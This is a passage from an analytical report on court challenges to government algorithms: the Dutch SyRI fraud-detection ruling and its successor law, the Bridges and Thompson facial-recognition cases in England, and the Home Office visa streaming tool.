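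The coalition relied on article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights because Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution. The two sides agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but disagreed about whether the need was pressing enough to justify SyRI. The judges sided with the state on this point. They cited undisputed figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and agreed that the government should use new technology to fight fraud.

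The coalition argued that SyRI could not be necessary because SyRI projects had found nothing, and that the government should check applications more strictly instead. The judges rejected both arguments. They reasoned that the European Court of Human Rights does not require a state to show in advance that a measure is effective, and that the coalition had not shown that better checks would remove the need for SyRI. The poor results in Eindhoven and Capelle, the coalition's best evidence from actual use, therefore hardly helped it in court.

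The judges also rejected the claim that SyRI collected data at random. The list of 17 categories was very long, but it was closed, and the purposes in the law were specific enough. The judges accepted in principle that the government could use risk profiles to choose whom to check.

### How secrecy counted against the state

The two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The coalition described it as a dragnet that used deep learning, a technique in which software learns patterns from data. The state said it was a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records and looked for discrepancies. The judges could not tell who was right because the state had disclosed neither the model nor its indicators, saying that people would change their behaviour if they knew what officials were looking for.

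That concern is reasonable for some indicators but not all. Vervloesem points out that officials had been checking water use long before SyRI, and that a fraudster is unlikely to leave a tap running to avoid suspicion. Secrecy also went beyond the indicators. In June 2018 two members of parliament drafted a motion calling for openness or, if the government would not publish its algorithms, an independent technical audit. Tamara van Ark, the state secretary responsible, advised against the motion, and it never came to a vote. An audit might have given the judges some of the information they later lacked without revealing anything to fraudsters.

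The state's account gave the judges the model's broad design, including the points and the cut-off, and a few examples of indicators. They did not learn how many indicators there were, how many points each carried or why the Inspectorate considered them valid. They also did not know which data a particular project had used or how analysts made the final selection. Based on the government's assurances to parliament, they assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time. But the law did not rule it out, and the ministry could adjust the model or develop new ones. Like the German judges three years later, the Dutch judges considered what the law would allow as well as what officials were doing.

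The judges found that the law did not strike the fair balance that article 8 requires because it was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". People SyRI flagged could not defend themselves against a risk report if they did not know that it existed or how the model had produced it. People it did not flag could not check whether officials had been entitled to use their data.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The coalition argued that if officials search only poor districts, they will find more irregularities there and take this as proof that these are problem areas. The judges held that searching such districts was not necessarily unlawful. But the model might make connections based on bias, for example against people with a low income or an immigrant background, and nobody outside the government could tell whether it did. The state pointed to the analysts who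 removed false positives, but their criteria were secret too. As in the South Wales facial recognition case, the claimants did not have to prove that the software was biased.

The judges also objected to how data use was checked, regardless of how the model worked. Each agency decided for itself whether its own data was necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data before a project began. The members of the steering group had an interest in finding fraud, and their advice was not binding. The state had carried out a data protection impact assessment for the law before the GDPR applied, but had not done one for any of the five projects. The judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not process, and the Council of State had given a similar warning in 2014.

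The court found the law inadequate without insight into the risk model "or at least without further legal safeguards to compensate" for the secrecy. It did not say that the government must publish its models, so a government could try to keep a model confidential if it let an independent body check it. The judges did not say what kind of check would be enough.

### What the court left undecided

The judges did not decide whether the law passed the quality-of-law test, because it had already failed on necessity. Proportionality is usually hard to argue when there is so little evidence of how a system works in practice, but the coalition won on it because the judges examined the law's safeguards rather than measured benefits and harms.

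The judges also left open whether a risk report was the kind of automated decision that the GDPR generally prohibits. The coalition argued that it was, because the human check was not meaningful. The judges said only that a report had a significant effect on the person concerned, even if no investigation followed. They also did not consider whether SyRI violated the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

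The coalition had asked for the risk models used in Eindhoven and Capelle. The court refused, saying that administrative courts had a procedure for such requests and that the state did not have to disclose a model merely because the law was unlawful. The models therefore stayed secret, although their secrecy was largely why the coalition won. The court also refused to order the state to destroy all the data collected for SyRI, because the request was too general.

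The ruling made the SyRI provisions non-binding on the four remaining organisations and the people they represented, which meant the whole population because Privacy First represents everyone in the Netherlands. A separate provision that let agencies exchange data to fight fraud without using SyRI remained in force. The judges gave the government no transition period, unlike in Hesse, where police relied on their software every day.

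A similar claim could probably have succeeded as early as the autumn of 2014, before the first project. The published rules already listed the data and provided for neither notice nor independent review, and organisations could sue without identifying a victim. The campaigners would have had less to say about poor neighbourhoods and the state's refusal to explain itself, and would have had to rely on older data protection law. But success would have prevented the search of about 12,000 addresses in Rotterdam.

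### No appeal, and a new law on pooling data

The ministry announced on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal and wanted to learn from the case and build a new system. The judgment was therefore final, but like the Marseille ruling, it does not bind other courts. According to Vervloesem, UWV and the tax authority began to reassess their own fraud detection systems.

The day after the announcement, the government introduced the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, known by its Dutch initials as the WGS. Critics immediately called it "Super SyRI" because it allowed agencies to pool data from even more sources. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 17 December 2020, at the height of the scandal over the tax authority's treatment of childcare benefit claimants. The Senate approved it after a minister reassured doubtful members of the centrist party D66, according to Computable, a Dutch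 IT news site. Voeten wrote incorrectly that the Senate had rejected it. The official gazette, Staatsblad, published the act, dated 19 June 2024, as *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024).

The WGS took effect on 1 March 2025 and covers four existing partnerships. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes their work:

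| Partnership | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Care and Safety Houses | Complex problems such as domestic violence, youth crime and severe confusion |
| Regional Information and Expertise Centres | Organised crime |
| Financial Expertise Centre | Illicit money in the financial sector |
| Criminal and Unaccountable Assets Infobox | Tracing hidden assets that may come from crime or tax evasion |

None of these partnerships exists to find welfare fraud, so the nickname is misleading about the law's purpose. It fits the method better, since agencies again combine their data on people, and some of the data can now come from banks. The FNV and the National Client Participation Council, which had both taken part in the SyRI case, opposed the WGS.

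The government responded to one of the court's objections by having people notified when the partnerships exchange their data. There are exceptions, and the minister had to assure senators that these would not become the norm. The critics said in 2020 that the bill did not address SyRI's serious faults. The notices weaken that criticism, but people cannot learn from them how an agency reached its conclusions about them. The law remained in force in November 2026, when the government sent parliament a review of its implementation by the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, according to 1848.nl's *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026).

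### Whether official thinking changed

Maranke Wieringa studied who held the government to account over SyRI, and when. She attended the hearing and collected parliamentary papers, press reports and 65 documents from the freedom of information request. She found that the data protection authority and the Council of State saw the problems early but could only advise. Parliament could have stopped SyRI but treated it as an administrative tool that needed no debate. The court could also stop it, but only years later, and it could review the law but not the software.

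Wieringa also noticed that the two sides were arguing about different things. The coalition asked whether the state should treat citizens as suspects, while the state's lawyers replied that the software was simple. The judges said it was not their task to decide how much value society should attach to each interest. Wieringa concludes that parliament has to ask these questions before a system exists, because the damage is hard to repair later. The judgment supports her, as it repeats several objections that members of parliament had in front of them when they approved SyRI.

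Voeten was more pessimistic. He interviewed three politicians and four campaigners, and concluded that the coalition had stopped SyRI without changing how the government thought about data. His interviewees suggested that the public cannot see such systems, that politicians gain few votes by opposing them, and that political change is slow. They also said it is awkward to campaign against a tool for catching fraudsters, and that governments now expect technology to solve social problems.

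These explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from one side of the dispute, and Voeten interviewed nobody from the ministry that ran SyRI. His main evidence was that the House passed the WGS within a year of the judgment, and the Senate's later approval strengthens that point. However, Vink reports that the coalition believes the Dutch public, which once barely noticed such systems, now considers them controversial.

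One of Voeten's interviewees also saw a political change. The campaigners had found no support in parliament against SyRI, but the WGS led to an intense debate that involved party leaders. Parliament also gave itself a role it had neglected in 2013. A second act, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024), published in the Staatsblad, requires the government to involve parliament before it adds another partnership to the existing four.

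## South Wales and London: two cases on live facial recognition

The Dutch judges had a detailed law to review but almost no information about the software. In South Wales, the police openly told the court how their facial recognition cameras worked, but no rule made clear whom officers could look for or where they could put the cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that this made the trial unlawful. Tomlinson (2020), in *Case law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's rules for using the same kind of cameras in London. Those rules were far more detailed than the ones in South Wales had been, and the London police were scanning far more people.

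### How the South Wales trial worked

South Wales Police led the national testing of live facial recognition, partly with Home Office money. It used NeoFace Watch, software from the Japanese company NEC, with cameras on vans or poles. The software picked out each face in the video and converted its features into a set of numbers called a biometric template. It compared this template with those of the people on the watchlist and gave each comparison a similarity score. It raised an alert if a score passed a threshold, which the force could adjust.

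An officer at a screen then compared the two pictures. If the officer thought they showed the same person, colleagues nearby could approach that person and, where the law allowed, search or arrest them.

Most of the watchlist pictures were custody photographs. A typical list had 400 to 800 people, and the contract set a maximum of 2,000. The lists included people wanted on warrants, suspects and missing people, but also people merely of possible interest for intelligence purposes.

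Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said the cameras had captured his image twice. On 21 December 2017, he came within about ten feet of a police van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area, before he knew what it was doing. The three watchlists that day held 919 people between them, including 382 wanted on warrants and, in effect, every crime suspect in the force's area. On 27 March 2018, he joined a protest outside a defence industry exhibition at a Cardiff arena, where the police had pointed the cameras at the entrance. The software correctly identified one person there, a woman who had made a false bomb report at the previous year's event, and police took no action against her.

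Bridges filed his claim in October 2018 with the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. Two High Court judges dismissed it in September 2019, and he appealed.

### What the false alerts mean

On the day Bridges went to Queen Street, the software raised ten alerts, two of which were wrong. Dominic Edgell, a police constable, reviewed the force's deployments over a longer period, from after the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017 until June 2018. According to the Court of Appeal, he counted 290 alerts, of which 208, or 72 percent, pointed to the wrong person.

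The 72 percent is a share of the alerts, not of the people scanned. Under the force's own procedure, false alerts should not exceed one per 1,000 faces. Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 people in a day, roughly the average in the trial, and five of them are on the watchlist. If the software finds four of the five and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it raises 14 alerts, ten of them wrong. That makes 71 percent of the alerts false, even though 99.9 percent of the people not on the watchlist did not trigger one.

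A passer-by wants to know how likely the cameras are to pick them out by mistake, which in this example is one in 1,000. An officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right, which here is less than one in three. Most alerts will be wrong whenever the wanted people in a crowd are much rarer than false alerts. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people walk past.

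### Five grounds of appeal

Bridges argued five points on appeal and won three of them.

| Ground | What Bridges argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of law | The rules left officers too free to decide whom to look for and where | Won |
| Proportionality | The judges should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned | Lost |
| Data protection impact assessment | The force's assessment misjudged how its cameras affected people's rights | Won |
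| Policy document | The High Court should have decided whether the force's document on sensitive data met the 2018 data protection act | Lost |
| Equality duty | The force had never properly checked the software for bias by race or sex | Won |

The argument about the policy document failed because both of Bridges's encounters happened before the 2018 act took effect, and because the police had since revised the document. The other four grounds matter more for later cases.

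#### Whom to look for, and where

By the time of the appeal, both sides accepted that the police had the power to use the cameras, but they disagreed about whether the rules for using them were precise enough to count as law under article 8.

English judges require more precise rules for more intrusive measures. The judges ranked live facial recognition as more intrusive than police notes on a regular protester, but less intrusive than keeping the fingerprints and DNA of people who had never been convicted. They considered it more intrusive than ordinary photography because it was new and automated, used sensitive data, and scanned huge numbers of people in whom the police had no interest.

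One of the force's documents said that a watchlist could include suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted the first three categories as objective. But the last could cover anyone who interested the police, and another force document did not mention it.

The rules on location were worse. The force's lawyer could point only to a passage saying that police had used the cameras at all kinds of events, from concerts to indoor arenas, which did not limit where they could use them next. The judges noted, for example, that no rule required officers to have reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be at the chosen location.

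The Court of Appeal judges declined to write better rules, but suggested that clear rules about who could be on a watchlist might largely settle where the police could use the system, because they would usually go where they expected to find those people. The judges also considered it crucial that the software immediately deleted the data of everyone it did not match, and wanted the rules to require this.

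Bridges's lawyers had also asked the judges to consider what might happen if the police connected the country's CCTV cameras to the software. They quoted a Supreme Court judge, Lord Kerr, who had written that courts should judge "the potential reach of the power rather than its actual use". The German Constitutional Court took much the same approach in 2023. The English judges refused to consider that possibility, pointing out that Lord Kerr had been in the minority and that they had to decide the case before them. Their refusal limited what Bridges could win and mattered again in the London case.

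#### The impact assessment

The win on the impact assessment was narrow. The judges rejected several criticisms of the document, which acknowledged the right to privacy and explained that the cameras would scan as many people as possible. They faulted it because it concluded that the scanning would be lawful and so never dealt with the risks of giving officers so much discretion. A force that wrote clear rules on whom officers could look for and where they could use the cameras would therefore remove most of this objection as well.

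#### The vendor's secret data

The equality duty required the force to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software was more likely to misidentify women or people from ethnic minorities. Its only assessment was a short one written in April 2017, when the trial began. The High Court thought that was enough, because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the duty is meant to make a public body look for problems it does not yet know about.

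One of the force's three answers was that an officer checked every alert before anyone acted on it. The judges replied that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and that in any case the force learned nothing about the software from the checks.

Edgell had also studied the alerts and seen no bias. Of the alerts for women, 82 percent were wrong, compared with 66 percent for men, but many of the false alerts for women matched them to just two people on the watchlist who had very common facial features. Nearly all the alerts, right or wrong, concerned people he classed as white northern Europeans. But nobody knew how many women, or how many Black or Asian people, had walked past without an alert, and without those numbers nobody can say how often the software goes wrong for each group. The software had deleted the data from the trial, so the force would have had to test it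 separately, with volunteers or footage of known people.

Finally, the force relied on a manager at the supplier, who said that the company had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of men and women and on a wide range of ethnic groups. The company would not release the details because it considered them commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University who gave evidence for Bridges, could therefore say that such software is often biased, but could not comment on this product. The judges understood why the company wanted confidentiality, but held that the police could not pass their duty on to a supplier. The force had also obtained the manager's statement only because Bridges had sued.

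The High Court had accepted the force's continuing reviews as the right approach for a trial, but the Court of Appeal thought a trial made it more important to gather the information. People challenging a system before it is deployed can use this part of the ruling to ask the public body what it did to check for bias. The body should be able to answer before it switches the system on.

#### Why small intrusions did not add up

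The judges did not need to rule on proportionality after finding the rules inadequate, but they did. The parties disagreed only about whether the police had struck a fair balance between Bridges's rights and the public interest. His lawyers argued that the judges should count the effect on everyone scanned on those two days. The judges answered that his claim was about the use of the cameras against him. They added that the effect on every other passer-by was as negligible as the effect on him, and that it did not become serious because many people shared it.

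This reasoning makes it very hard to challenge mass scanning as disproportionate, because the usual complaint is that a small intrusion happens to a great many people. But the judges thought that in a challenge to a general policy, rather than to two particular deployments, it might be right to weigh the impact on everyone affected.

#### The remedy

Bridges had asked for damages, but by the end both sides agreed that a declaration would be enough. The judges preferred the police's draft, which stated that the use of the cameras on both dates and since then had not been in accordance with the law, that the impact assessment was therefore deficient, and that the force had breached the equality duty. *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), an article from the barristers' set Deka Chambers, called the result a narrow victory. The data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), welcomed it as a useful step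 towards a clear legal framework.

South Wales Police did not appeal. It rewrote its policies and returned to live facial recognition in 2022.

### Shaun Thompson and his brother

The Metropolitan Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2016 and moved to regular use in January 2020, seven months before the Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling in favour of South Wales Police. The London case therefore challenged a system already in full use.

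On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence, walked past the cameras near London Bridge station. The software matched him with his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after allegedly assaulting Thompson, and officers stopped Thompson. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the judgment in the case he brought, records that the officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking his brother's police record and seeing a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone.

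Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, saw this happen and joined him in the case. She said the cameras had kept her away from public events, including a protest at the King's coronation.

Thompson and Carlo sued in May 2024. Within two weeks the police asked them to pause the case while the force reviewed its policy, accepting that parts of it might look more permissive than intended. The claimants refused, but a judge granted the pause, and a new policy came into force on 11 September. In November the claimants amended their claim to challenge the new policy. In December the police settled the original part of the claim and agreed to pay Thompson.

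The lawsuit was only partly responsible for the new policy, because the force had decided on a review in March, ten weeks before the claimants sued. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the policy that applied when the officers stopped Thompson. The judges in 2026 did not see any part of that earlier policy.

### The rules London adopted

Under the 2024 policy, the police may use the cameras only in three "use cases". Each has its own rules on where the cameras can go and whose pictures officers can load.

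| Use case | Where | Who can be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| A: hotspots | A small area with high or fast-rising crime, or one where police expect to find missing people. Access routes within about 300 metres also count. | For crime: suspects in the kinds of offence common there, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and some people under court orders or supervision. For missing people: everyone the force is looking for. |
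| B: protective security | In and around critical infrastructure such as an airport, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat | People with terrorism convictions, suspects in crimes that threaten the public, people banned from the place, and others |
| C: specific intelligence | Where intelligence indicates that a particular person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime |

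The police have used the cameras at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival under use case B. The court case was mostly about crime hotspots.

To find the hotspots, the force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. Analysts score each hexagon on the number of crimes there over three years, the harm they caused, and the number of days on which they happened. They also adjust each score to account for neighbouring hexagons, so that it matters little which side of a boundary a crime falls on. A hexagon can qualify if its crime rate, or the speed at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for its local policing area.

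Because each hexagon is compared only with others in the same policing area, about a quarter of the hexagons in every London policing area will count as hotspots, however low the area's crime rate.

A senior officer must authorise each deployment in writing beforehand. The officer must be satisfied that the deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, that no less intrusive method would do, and that it strikes a fair balance with people's rights. The policy lists sensitive places, such as schools, clinics and places of worship, where people expect more privacy. An alert alone is not normally enough to justify an arrest.

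### Why the judges upheld the rules

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), they asked whether the rules were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, meaning those made on an officer's whim. A power can be broad without being arbitrary, so showing that the police had wide discretion was not enough.

The judges thought the defects found in the South Wales case were absent in London. The watchlist categories were specific, the use cases limited the locations, and the authorising officer had to consider proportionality every time. The claimants objected that police could identify a hotspot from "operational experience", which they likened to a hunch. The judges took the phrase to mean the force's collective knowledge of where crime was high or rising, and thought it would be odd to expect police to ignore that.

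The claimants' best point was that, for a crime hotspot, the police do not need any reason to think that a particular wanted person will be there. The force's lawyer accepted that three categories on the list had no connection with the location: suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders. The Court of Appeal had expected the choice of people and the choice of place to be closely connected in practice, but had never required this. The 2026 judges also found it telling that the claimants did not name any specific safeguard that the policy lacked.

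The judges also said that if the cameras were already looking for some people in a place, adding others to the list made no difference to the innocent. Adding names doesn't change the number of faces scanned, but it probably increases false alerts, because each extra name gives the software another chance to make a mistake. The judgment cites a 2023 National Physical Laboratory test of the force's software, which found one false match per 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 people and one per 6,000 with a list of 10,000. Lists in London average more than 15,000 people.

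In practice the force has done much better than those tests suggest. Between 11 September 2024 and 10 May 2025 it scanned about 1.7 million people in 130 deployments. At one false match per 6,000 faces, that would have meant about 285 false alerts. There were none in the rest of 2024 and 12 between January and 10 October 2025, even though that count covers five more months. The main reason is probably the force's decision to raise its threshold from 0.6, the setting in the tests, to 0.64 in July 2024. It did so two months after the lawsuit began, though the judgment does not connect the two events. In the months before the new policy, 2.1 percent of alerts were false, compared with 72 percent in South Wales.

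### The evidence the judges refused

The claimants wanted to show that the rules on hotspots hardly restricted the police. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated that 47 percent of the police district could count as a crime hotspot. Adding the surrounding access areas brought the total to 85 percent. When the police objected that he had included back gardens and the Thames, he counted only roads and paths and got 62 percent. The police put the figure at 7.6 percent of London, after excluding places where they could not physically put cameras.

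These numbers measure different things, so they cannot settle the argument. The police figure is based on hotspots covering 25 percent of London, while Utley's estimate is close to 50 percent. One likely reason for the gap is that the policy accepts areas with either a high crime rate or a fast rise in crime, and these two groups of areas may barely overlap.

The judges refused to admit Utley's reports. They wrote that he had examined only one part of the policy, and that the share of London that part covered did not show whether officers' decisions were arbitrary. The claimants had not challenged the choice of the top quarter as the cut-off. They argued that police could go to almost any crowded place, but had not asked Utley to study how crowded the hotspots were. Lindsey Chiswick, the senior Metropolitan Police official responsible for the technology, had answered that point with examples.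 About 97 faces a minute passed the cameras at a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, compared with about nine in Thornton Heath. Tower Bridge and the Tate Modern were busy but did not qualify.

The refusal was a little strict. Under the precedents the judges relied on, the breadth of a power can matter if it makes the power's effects hard to foresee, and a map of where police may go is somewhat relevant to that. But Utley's figures would have been far more useful in an argument that the scanning was excessive, which the claimants had chosen not to make.

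The judges also excluded two of Carlo's witness statements, mostly because they contained opinion and argument. One included her account of police stopping people who had covered their faces near the cameras. The judges said this concerned how officers applied the policy, which was not the subject of the claim. They also refused one of Chiswick's statements and criticised both sides for exchanging increasingly irrelevant evidence.

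### What the claimants left out

Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or rely on the equality duty. Their lawyer argued only briefly that the rules might lead police to use the cameras more in areas with large ethnic minority communities. The judges accepted that discrimination could make a policy unlawful, but found this argument too thin to consider.

The claimants had understandable reasons to concentrate on quality of law. Bridges had won on that ground, and the equality duty had become harder to argue. The force had commissioned the laboratory tests, which it said showed no statistically significant differences by race or sex, and the claimants did not dispute this. But tests of the software do not show whether police choose locations fairly, and the claimants could have pressed that point.

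Leaving out proportionality was probably the bigger loss. The claim attacked a general policy, and the Court of Appeal had said that in such a case it might be right to weigh the effect on everyone. The claimants could have weighed 1.7 million scans against the number of people found. According to a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, the police on average identified 0.06 percent of the people on a watchlist, or about nine people per deployment. The claimants might still have lost, because finding nine wanted people may well justify an hour or two of brief scans that leave no record. The judges also quoted the earlier remark that small intrusions do not multiply. But no English court has yet decided whether a policy on this scale is proportionate.

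William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, made a similar criticism on the legal blog Inforrm. He called the omission of the equality duty a missed opportunity and wrote that the legality of the London policy rests on an incomplete analysis.

The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras, calling their possible consequences speculation, although they noted that the police had recently installed some in Croydon. As in the South Wales case, they would not judge a power by what it might lead to. This is a serious obstacle to challenging a system early in England. Fixed cameras can scan a street every day, while a van leaves after a few hours, but a claimant may have to wait until fixed cameras are in regular use to get a ruling on them.

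### Safeguards, or a guide to expansion

The Bridges ruling arguably succeeded in forcing the police to adopt real safeguards. London's watchlist rules no longer have a vague category for intelligence purposes, and officers must justify each location in writing. London's police also paid for independent bias tests, which South Wales Police had failed to do. Thompson's case gave the London force another reason to clarify its policy.

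A more pessimistic view is that the judges showed the police how to expand their use of the technology lawfully. In about two years, South Wales Police scanned some 500,000 faces, with a few hundred people on each watchlist. London's police scanned more than three times as many in eight months, using watchlists roughly twenty times as long, under rules they had written and could rewrite. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, called the 2026 judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety", according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*.

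There is good evidence for both views because the ruling dealt with how officers choose people and places, while the expansion was in the number of deployments. The ruling set no limit on scale, so a force can satisfy the Court of Appeal's test completely and still scan millions of people. Bridges's claim, which concerned two afternoons in Cardiff, was poorly suited to setting such a limit. But it would be wrong to blame the ruling for the growth. London had already moved to regular use before the Court of Appeal ruled, and without the ruling it could have expanded with looser rules.

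The courts have also been slow. According to *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, more than five years passed between Bridges and the next judgment on public bodies' use of AI. In that time, live facial recognition went from an experiment to a routine police method, and forces gained years of results to cite in its favour.

### After the London judgment

Thompson said he intended to appeal, according to Inforrm. An appeal would normally be confined to the points he had already argued, so it would be difficult to raise proportionality there for the first time.

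Parliament may settle some of these questions sooner. The Home Office closed a consultation on police use of biometrics in February 2026, and in November it announced a law specifically on police facial recognition in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*. Page expected the London judgment to influence future law in the police's favour. That seems likely, since ministers can now model a law on London's policy, which has survived a court challenge. But a statute could also regulate permanent cameras and the overall amount of scanning, which the judges did not rule on.

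Campaigners have meanwhile turned to forces that are new to facial recognition. In August 2026 eight groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, wrote to Nottinghamshire Police to demand an immediate halt to its proposed rollout. The force had described the technology as "just another tool to fight crime". Collings (2026) reports in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt* that the groups rejected this description on the grounds that the cameras take biometric data from everyone who walks past and treat them all as suspects.

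If the groups went to court, the London judgment would not automatically protect Nottinghamshire Police, because each force relies on its own policy. A claimant could compare the force's rules on watchlists and locations with London's and ask what it had done to check for bias. If the force had copied London's rules and could show that it had tested properly for bias, the claimant would probably need the proportionality argument that Thompson and Carlo left out.

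## UK visa and exam algorithms: withdrawn before a judgment

The Home Office agreed to stop using software that rated visa applicants by risk a week before the Court of Appeal ruled for Edward Bridges on 11 August 2020. Six days after the ruling, ministers abandoned an algorithm built to set A-level grades in England for a single summer. No judge ruled on either system. The visa tool had been in use for five years, so the case against it came long after deployment. The exam algorithm was dropped four days after students got their A-level results.

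### How the visa tool rated people

The Home Office began introducing what it called the streaming tool in 2015. Bolt (2017), then the independent inspector of borders and immigration, described the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*. The software applied a series of yes/no questions to the data on an application form and rated the applicant green for low risk, amber for medium or red for high. An official then decided whether to grant the visa.

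The Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities, and the tool automatically rated applicants of those nationalities red. For other applicants, nationality could combine with other factors to produce an amber or red rating. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that a nationality could join the list because its travellers had caused many "adverse events", such as overstaying or working illegally. A refused visa also counted as an adverse event, so the tool's own ratings could help keep a country on the list.

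Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and both groups would behave equally well in Britain. Applicants from the first country, which is on the list, are rated red, and those from the second are rated green. At the refusal rates Bolt found in Croydon, officials would refuse about 514 of the first group and 36 of the second. Those refusals would give the first country 478 more adverse events at the next review, even though its travellers had behaved no worse. Real red applicants were probably riskier on average, so the true effect would be smaller but in the same direction.

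The Equality Act 2010 generally forbids officials from treating people worse because of their nationality. But a minister can authorise them to examine applications from some nationalities more rigorously, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation. The tool was therefore easier to defend legally if its colours only told officials how closely to examine an application and did not influence the decision. Bolt had figures for visitor visas at the Croydon office in January and February 2017.

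| Rating | Applications | Visas granted | Decisions expected per official per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 96.36% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 81.08% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 48.59% | 25 |

Foxglove, a non-profit that brings legal cases about technology, argued that the gap in approval rates between red and green applications showed confirmation bias, with officials looking for evidence to support the colour. The gap alone cannot show this, because a tool that predicted risk accurately would produce a gap even if it had no influence on officials. In applications to settle in Britain, officials in Croydon approved a larger share of reds (72 percent) than of ambers (62.5 percent), so they did not simply follow the colours.

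The way managers checked decisions is better evidence. They concentrated on decisions that went against the rating, and an official who approved a red application had to justify it to someone more senior, so following the colour meant less work. When inspectors disputed decisions, managers also seemed to use the rating to defend them. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, Foxglove cited Bolt's report as saying that the tool had become a "de facto decision-making tool". Bolt had warned only of a risk that it would become one.

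### The claim and the terms

Lawyers learned of the tool when officials showed it to a group of them visiting the visa centre in Sheffield, Computer Weekly reported. Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), an immigration law charity, then spent a long time getting information out of the Home Office. The Digital Freedom Fund (2020) gave them an emergency grant for the letter before claim and later paid for the rest of the litigation. JCWI filed for judicial review in June 2020, according to *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020).

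JCWI argued that the tool directly discriminated on grounds of race, which includes nationality under the Equality Act. It also argued that feeding refusals back into the ratings was irrational, a ground on which English judges can strike down a decision, and that the Home Office had not carried out the required data protection impact assessment. The Home Office's defence, quoted in IT Pro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*, was that the tool "is only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

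Government lawyers told Foxglove in a letter on 3 August that the Home Office would suspend the tool from 7 August and redesign the process by 30 October. Until then, officials would sort applications by facts about the individual and ignore nationality. The redesign would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, and the Home Office promised to carry out and disclose equality and data protection impact assessments for any new system, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an announcement by the claimant's barristers.

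Chai Patel of JCWI called the case the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system, as reported in EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*. He said the decision to suspend the tool "effectively concedes the claim". He was right in practical terms, since JCWI had asked the court to halt the tool pending a review and the Home Office halted it. But JCWI had also asked for a declaration that the tool was unlawful, and it did not get one. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory and never revealed how the tool weighed different factors. The reported terms offered no remedy to people whom officials had already refused.

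### The system that replaced it

The first replacement was a manual check of whether a visitor met four conditions: recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in most of Europe; a trip costing no more than a tenth of their annual income; two years in work, for the applicant or a sponsor; and a stay of less than a month. Staff sent anyone who met at least three to a junior official as "non-complex" and everyone else to a more senior one. None of the conditions concerns nationality, but people from rich countries probably meet them more easily.

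The Home Office went back to using nationality within about a year. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, reports that the policy of 30 October 2021, exactly a year after the deadline for the redesign, restored a list of nationalities for closer examination under a new ministerial authorisation. Officials had already updated such a list in April 2021. In November 2021 the Home Office automated much of the sorting again, with a database called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS).

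Neal succeeded Bolt as inspector and examined the new system. At the end of 2022 it contained 41 risk profiles that sent applicants to senior officials, covering 21 nationalities. Each profile combined nationality with other facts, such as the visa centre used, so unlike under the old tool, no nationality automatically led to closer scrutiny. Every profile had an equality impact assessment. Neal thought these were generally very good, although 10 of the 45 he was given were overdue for review. He concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law.

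Some of the old problems remained, however. One profile covered every applicant of a certain nationality who sought a six-month visa at a particular centre, because about 6 percent of such applicants had later claimed asylum. The inspectors thought it too broad. It also specified no checks for officials to make, so it seems to have achieved little beyond delay. Managers told the inspectors that they were also sorting applicants by age, which the published policy did not mention.

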